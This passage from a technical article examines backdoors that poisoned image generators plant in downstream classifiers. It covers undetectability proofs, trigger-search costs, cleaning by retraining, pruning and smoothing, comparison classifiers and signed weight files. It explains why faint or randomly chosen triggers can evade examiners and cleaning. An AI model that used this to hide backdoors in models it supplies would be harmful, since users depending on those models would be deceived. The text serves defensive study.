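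Their guarantee is also weaker than the one in the 2022 definition. The examiner's advantage shrinks towards zero as the layers get wider, but it may shrink slowly, and the theorem gives no bound on it for a network of a given size. In their experiments, an accuracy test would probably often have made an examiner suspicious if they knew the original network's accuracy. On photographs of house numbers, one network's accuracy was 94.3% both before and after they added noise, but averaged 85.2% with the backdoor. A vision transformer, however, lost only 0.2 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, and its backdoor worked on 99.6% of triggered images.

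Choudhary and colleagues also tried three published detectors on nine combinations of network and dataset, and the detectors' average advantage was 0.12. One detector reached 0.50 on two of the combinations, though each figure came from only ten backdoored models and ten noisy copies.

### Whether the proofs apply to a poisoning generator

All these theorems concern classifiers. One could define undetectability similarly for generators, replacing the two kinds of classifier with clean and poisoned generators, but the existing proofs wouldn't automatically apply.

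The undetectability proofs also require the attacker to control the examined model's weights, or at least the random numbers used to produce them. The user of a poisoned generator trains the downstream classifier with untampered code and their own random numbers, so the theorems about tampered classifiers don't cover that classifier either.

The greatest difference is that a backdoored classifier in these theorems can behave normally on almost all ordinary inputs, while a generator that poisons classifiers has to produce different images in normal use than a clean generator would.

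For the attack to work, a poisoned generator must produce a different distribution of labelled images from a clean one. If the distributions were identical, the same training program would produce the same range of classifiers from either, and the attack would have no effect. Someone who knows the trigger can test for this difference without the generator's weights, by training a classifier on its images and measuring the attack success rate.

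This argument puts only a very low limit on how much P and Q must differ. Let D be the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event, such as "the image is a striped airplane". For sets of n independent images, the largest such difference is at most n times D. A test on n images with advantage a therefore requires

D ≥ a / n

With 50,000 images and an advantage of 0.9, D could be as low as 0.000018. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, D was probably at least 0.1, because about a tenth of the generated images should have been striped airplanes. But the argument does not rule out an attack that changes each image's probabilities far less.

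Someone without the trigger may be unable to detect the poisoning even if someone with it can, just as only the holder of an encryption key can tell an encrypted message from random noise. In the formal definition, the examiner's program is fixed before the attacker chooses a key. If every attacker used the same stripes as a trigger, a program built to look for those stripes would detect the backdoor. If attackers chose at random from an enormous collection of triggers, a program built for one would miss nearly all the others.

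An examiner can try every possible trigger only if there are few enough of them. If the examiner knows that the trigger is a four-by-four block of black or white pixels in one corner, there are 65,536 possibilities. After training one classifier on the generator's images, the examiner could try every block on 100 test images with about 6.6 million classifications, which a graphics card can do easily. An eight-by-eight block has about 18 billion billion possibilities, too many to try one by one. A search could still succeed if blocks that nearly match the trigger partly work, because the examiner could then improve the guess step by step.

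People without the trigger may often be able to detect this kind of poisoning, since the user's classifier learns the trigger from the generated images alone. An examiner with a clean generator of the same design could train a network to tell the two generators' images apart. If a classifier can learn to associate stripes with "airplane", this network could probably learn to associate them with the suspect generator. However, most users have no clean generator for comparison, and two clean generators from separate training runs would also produce slightly different images.

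The hard problems behind the white-box theorems may not help the attacker here, though the argument for this is plausible rather than proven. Goldwasser and colleagues cite evidence that broad families of statistical methods fail on the lattice-type problem. If an attacker hid a trigger in the images that well, ordinary training might also fail to learn it, and there would be no backdoor.

Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that backdoors planted by poisoning the training data are detectable, because spectral methods can find them. But those methods can miss some poisoned classes. *Pick your Poison* (2023) formally defines data poisoning and reports a trade-off between undetectability and robustness, so an attacker who makes a backdoor harder to detect may also make it easier to repair. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) examines how poisoning relates to cryptographic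 backdoors. The constructions described above don't settle whether backdoors planted by a poisoning generator can be undetectable.

### Cleaning a generator without finding the backdoor

A user could try to remove a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. Rawat and colleagues, whose generators produce a hidden image only when given a special input, suggest training the generator further to reproduce its own ordinary images. Neural networks tend to lose behaviour that further training doesn't include, so the generator may stop producing the hidden image.

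They tested a more expensive version on MNIST, in which a new generator G′ learns to imitate the suspect generator G. Training makes this average over ordinary random inputs z as small as possible:

E[ ‖ G′(z) − G(z) ‖² ]

Before this treatment, the squared distance between the images produced by the special inputs and the hidden devil's face was less than 0.5. Afterwards it was about 2,300 for the two attacks that modified an existing generator, and 980 and 1,418 for the two that trained one from scratch, which Rawat and colleagues consider the hardest to clean. The method worked moderately well, but they doubt it would be practical for very large generators.

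It depends on G's ordinary images being clean. With Lu and colleagues' generator, the ordinary airplanes have stripes, so a perfect imitation has them too. Suppose G′ copies everything correctly except that it leaves out the trigger pattern d, which appears in a share q of the images. The average above is then

q · ‖d‖²

and training lowers it by putting the trigger back. A very faint trigger might get lost in copying because leaving it out costs so little, but the user would have no way of knowing whether this had happened.

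Pruning has the same limitation. Rawat and colleagues removed the half of one layer's units that were least active on ordinary inputs. This badly distorted the hidden image in three of the four attacks and changed ordinary digits only slightly. In a poisoning generator, the units that draw the trigger are active whenever it makes an image of the target class, so this method could easily leave them in place.

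The user could instead train the generator further on real images that they trust. This would at least give it examples of airplanes without stripes. The user would need trusted images of every class, since they don't know which one is the target. None of these studies tested further training on a poisoning generator. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that an attacker can rewrite a neural network so that it gives the same outputs but doesn't change under ordinary further training. If a generator stayed exactly the same after hours of training, though, the user would have good reason to discard it.

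### Removing a backdoor from the classifier

Users can also train the downstream classifier further. *Pick your Poison* reports repairing poisoned classifiers with trusted images equal to 1% of the training data for CIFAR-10 and 2.5% for ImageNet, while losing less than 2% in accuracy. This is encouraging for users of generators, because their classifiers also get their backdoors from training images.

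The results were much less consistent when Choudhary and colleagues trained their own backdoored classifiers further on a similar amount of clean data. On house numbers, one network's attack success rate fell from 80.4% to 3.1%. On CIFAR-10, two of the three networks still had rates above 99% after 20 passes through the data. Accuracy on clean images often recovered after a single pass, so a user could easily have believed the repair had worked. These backdoors were written directly into the weights, and backdoors learned from images may be easier to remove.

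In *smoothing*, the user runs the unmodified classifier on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and averages the answers. Inputs that are close together then get nearly the same result, so a small trigger can't change the answer much. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this works whatever the attacker did to the classifier, but only for triggers smaller than a limit set by the amount of noise. More noise raises the limit but lowers accuracy.

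Triggers can differ greatly in size by this measure. If black is 0 and white is 1, turning one greyscale pixel from black to white moves the image a distance of 1. Stripes that change brightness by up to 40 of 255 steps move a CIFAR-10 image by about 6, because they alter every pixel. Smoothing that protects against a bright corner pixel could therefore fail against stripes that look much fainter.

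Choudhary and colleagues argue that researchers should put more effort into removing backdoors without finding them first. They point to *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), a theoretical paper on this subject that Goldwasser co-wrote.

### Training one's own generator

A user who trains a generator from scratch doesn't have to trust weights supplied by someone else. This may be practical for a small DAGAN. But StyleGAN, a large generator of human faces, takes more than 41 days to train on one graphics card, while Rawat and colleagues tampered with an existing copy in less than a day.

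Training a generator from scratch takes computing time and enough clean images, and people often want a generator because they have too few. Images collected from the internet could already contain a trigger, which the new generator would learn. Starting from somebody else's trained model saves time, but its weights could also contain a hidden backdoor.

A customer who pays a contractor to train the generator could ask for a mathematical proof that the contractor ran the agreed program. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss such proofs for classifiers. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, since an attacker can plant the random-feature backdoor through those alone. Producing the proof takes the contractor considerably more work than the training. The customer must also be able to specify the training in advance, which is difficult for someone who is paying for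 expertise. For a generator, the agreement would have to fix the training images too, because Rance and colleagues planted their backdoor through those.

### Keeping a classifier for comparison

The user can train a second classifier on the real images alone and run it alongside the one trained with generated images. If the real images are clean, the generator can't have given the second classifier a backdoor. When an attacker puts stripes on a cat, the poisoned classifier will probably label it "airplane" and the second will probably label it "cat". The user can notice this disagreement without knowing the trigger.

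Comparing the two classifiers once, before use, isn't enough, because ordinary test images don't carry the trigger. The user has to keep running both while the system is in use, and decide what happens when their outputs differ. If the system acts only when the outputs match, an attacker with the trigger can usually stop it from acting but can't choose the output it acts on.

The drawback is that classifiers without backdoors also disagree with each other. In Lu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, a classifier trained only on real images was right 93.8% of the time, and one trained with the striped generator was right 94.2% of the time. At least one must be wrong whenever they disagree, so they disagree on at most 12% of clean images, the sum of their error rates, and at least 0.4%, the difference. Out of 10,000 clean images, somebody would have to check between 40 and 1,200. The same number of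 disagreements would be more worrying if the suspect classifier gave the same class in many of them than if its answers were spread over all ten.

Collins and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared models. Two clean models with different random features gave unrelated answers on individual inputs, so the researchers compared overall statistics instead.

This safeguard is weakest where generators are most useful. With five real examples of each character, Antoniou and colleagues' classifier was right 69% of the time without generated images and 82% of the time with them. Classifiers with these accuracies would disagree on at least 13% of clean images and possibly on as many as 49%. A user who always took the answer of the classifier trained only on real images would be safe from the generator's backdoor but would lose the accuracy gained from the generated images.

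### Signed model files

Digital signatures can also protect a generator's weight file. The publisher signs the file with a private key, and the user checks the signature with the publisher's public key. The check fails if anyone changes even one weight after signing. Under the standard definition, an attacker cannot forge a valid signature with any efficient program, even after obtaining signatures on many other files of the attacker's choosing.

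Checking the publisher's signature on a weights file protects users from a tampered copy on an unofficial site, or from an attacker who has re-registered a trusted publisher's old name but doesn't have the private key. The check works only if the user gets the public key from a reliable source, because an attacker can sign a poisoned file with their own key and supply the matching public key.

A valid signature is not evidence that the weights are clean. In the one-pixel program from earlier, a publisher can sign the file that whitens the corner as easily as the file that leaves it unchanged. The signature is still valid if the publisher is the attacker or unknowingly built on a poisoned model. A signature is more useful after someone finds a backdoor, because it identifies the key that signed the file and lets other users check whether they have the same version.
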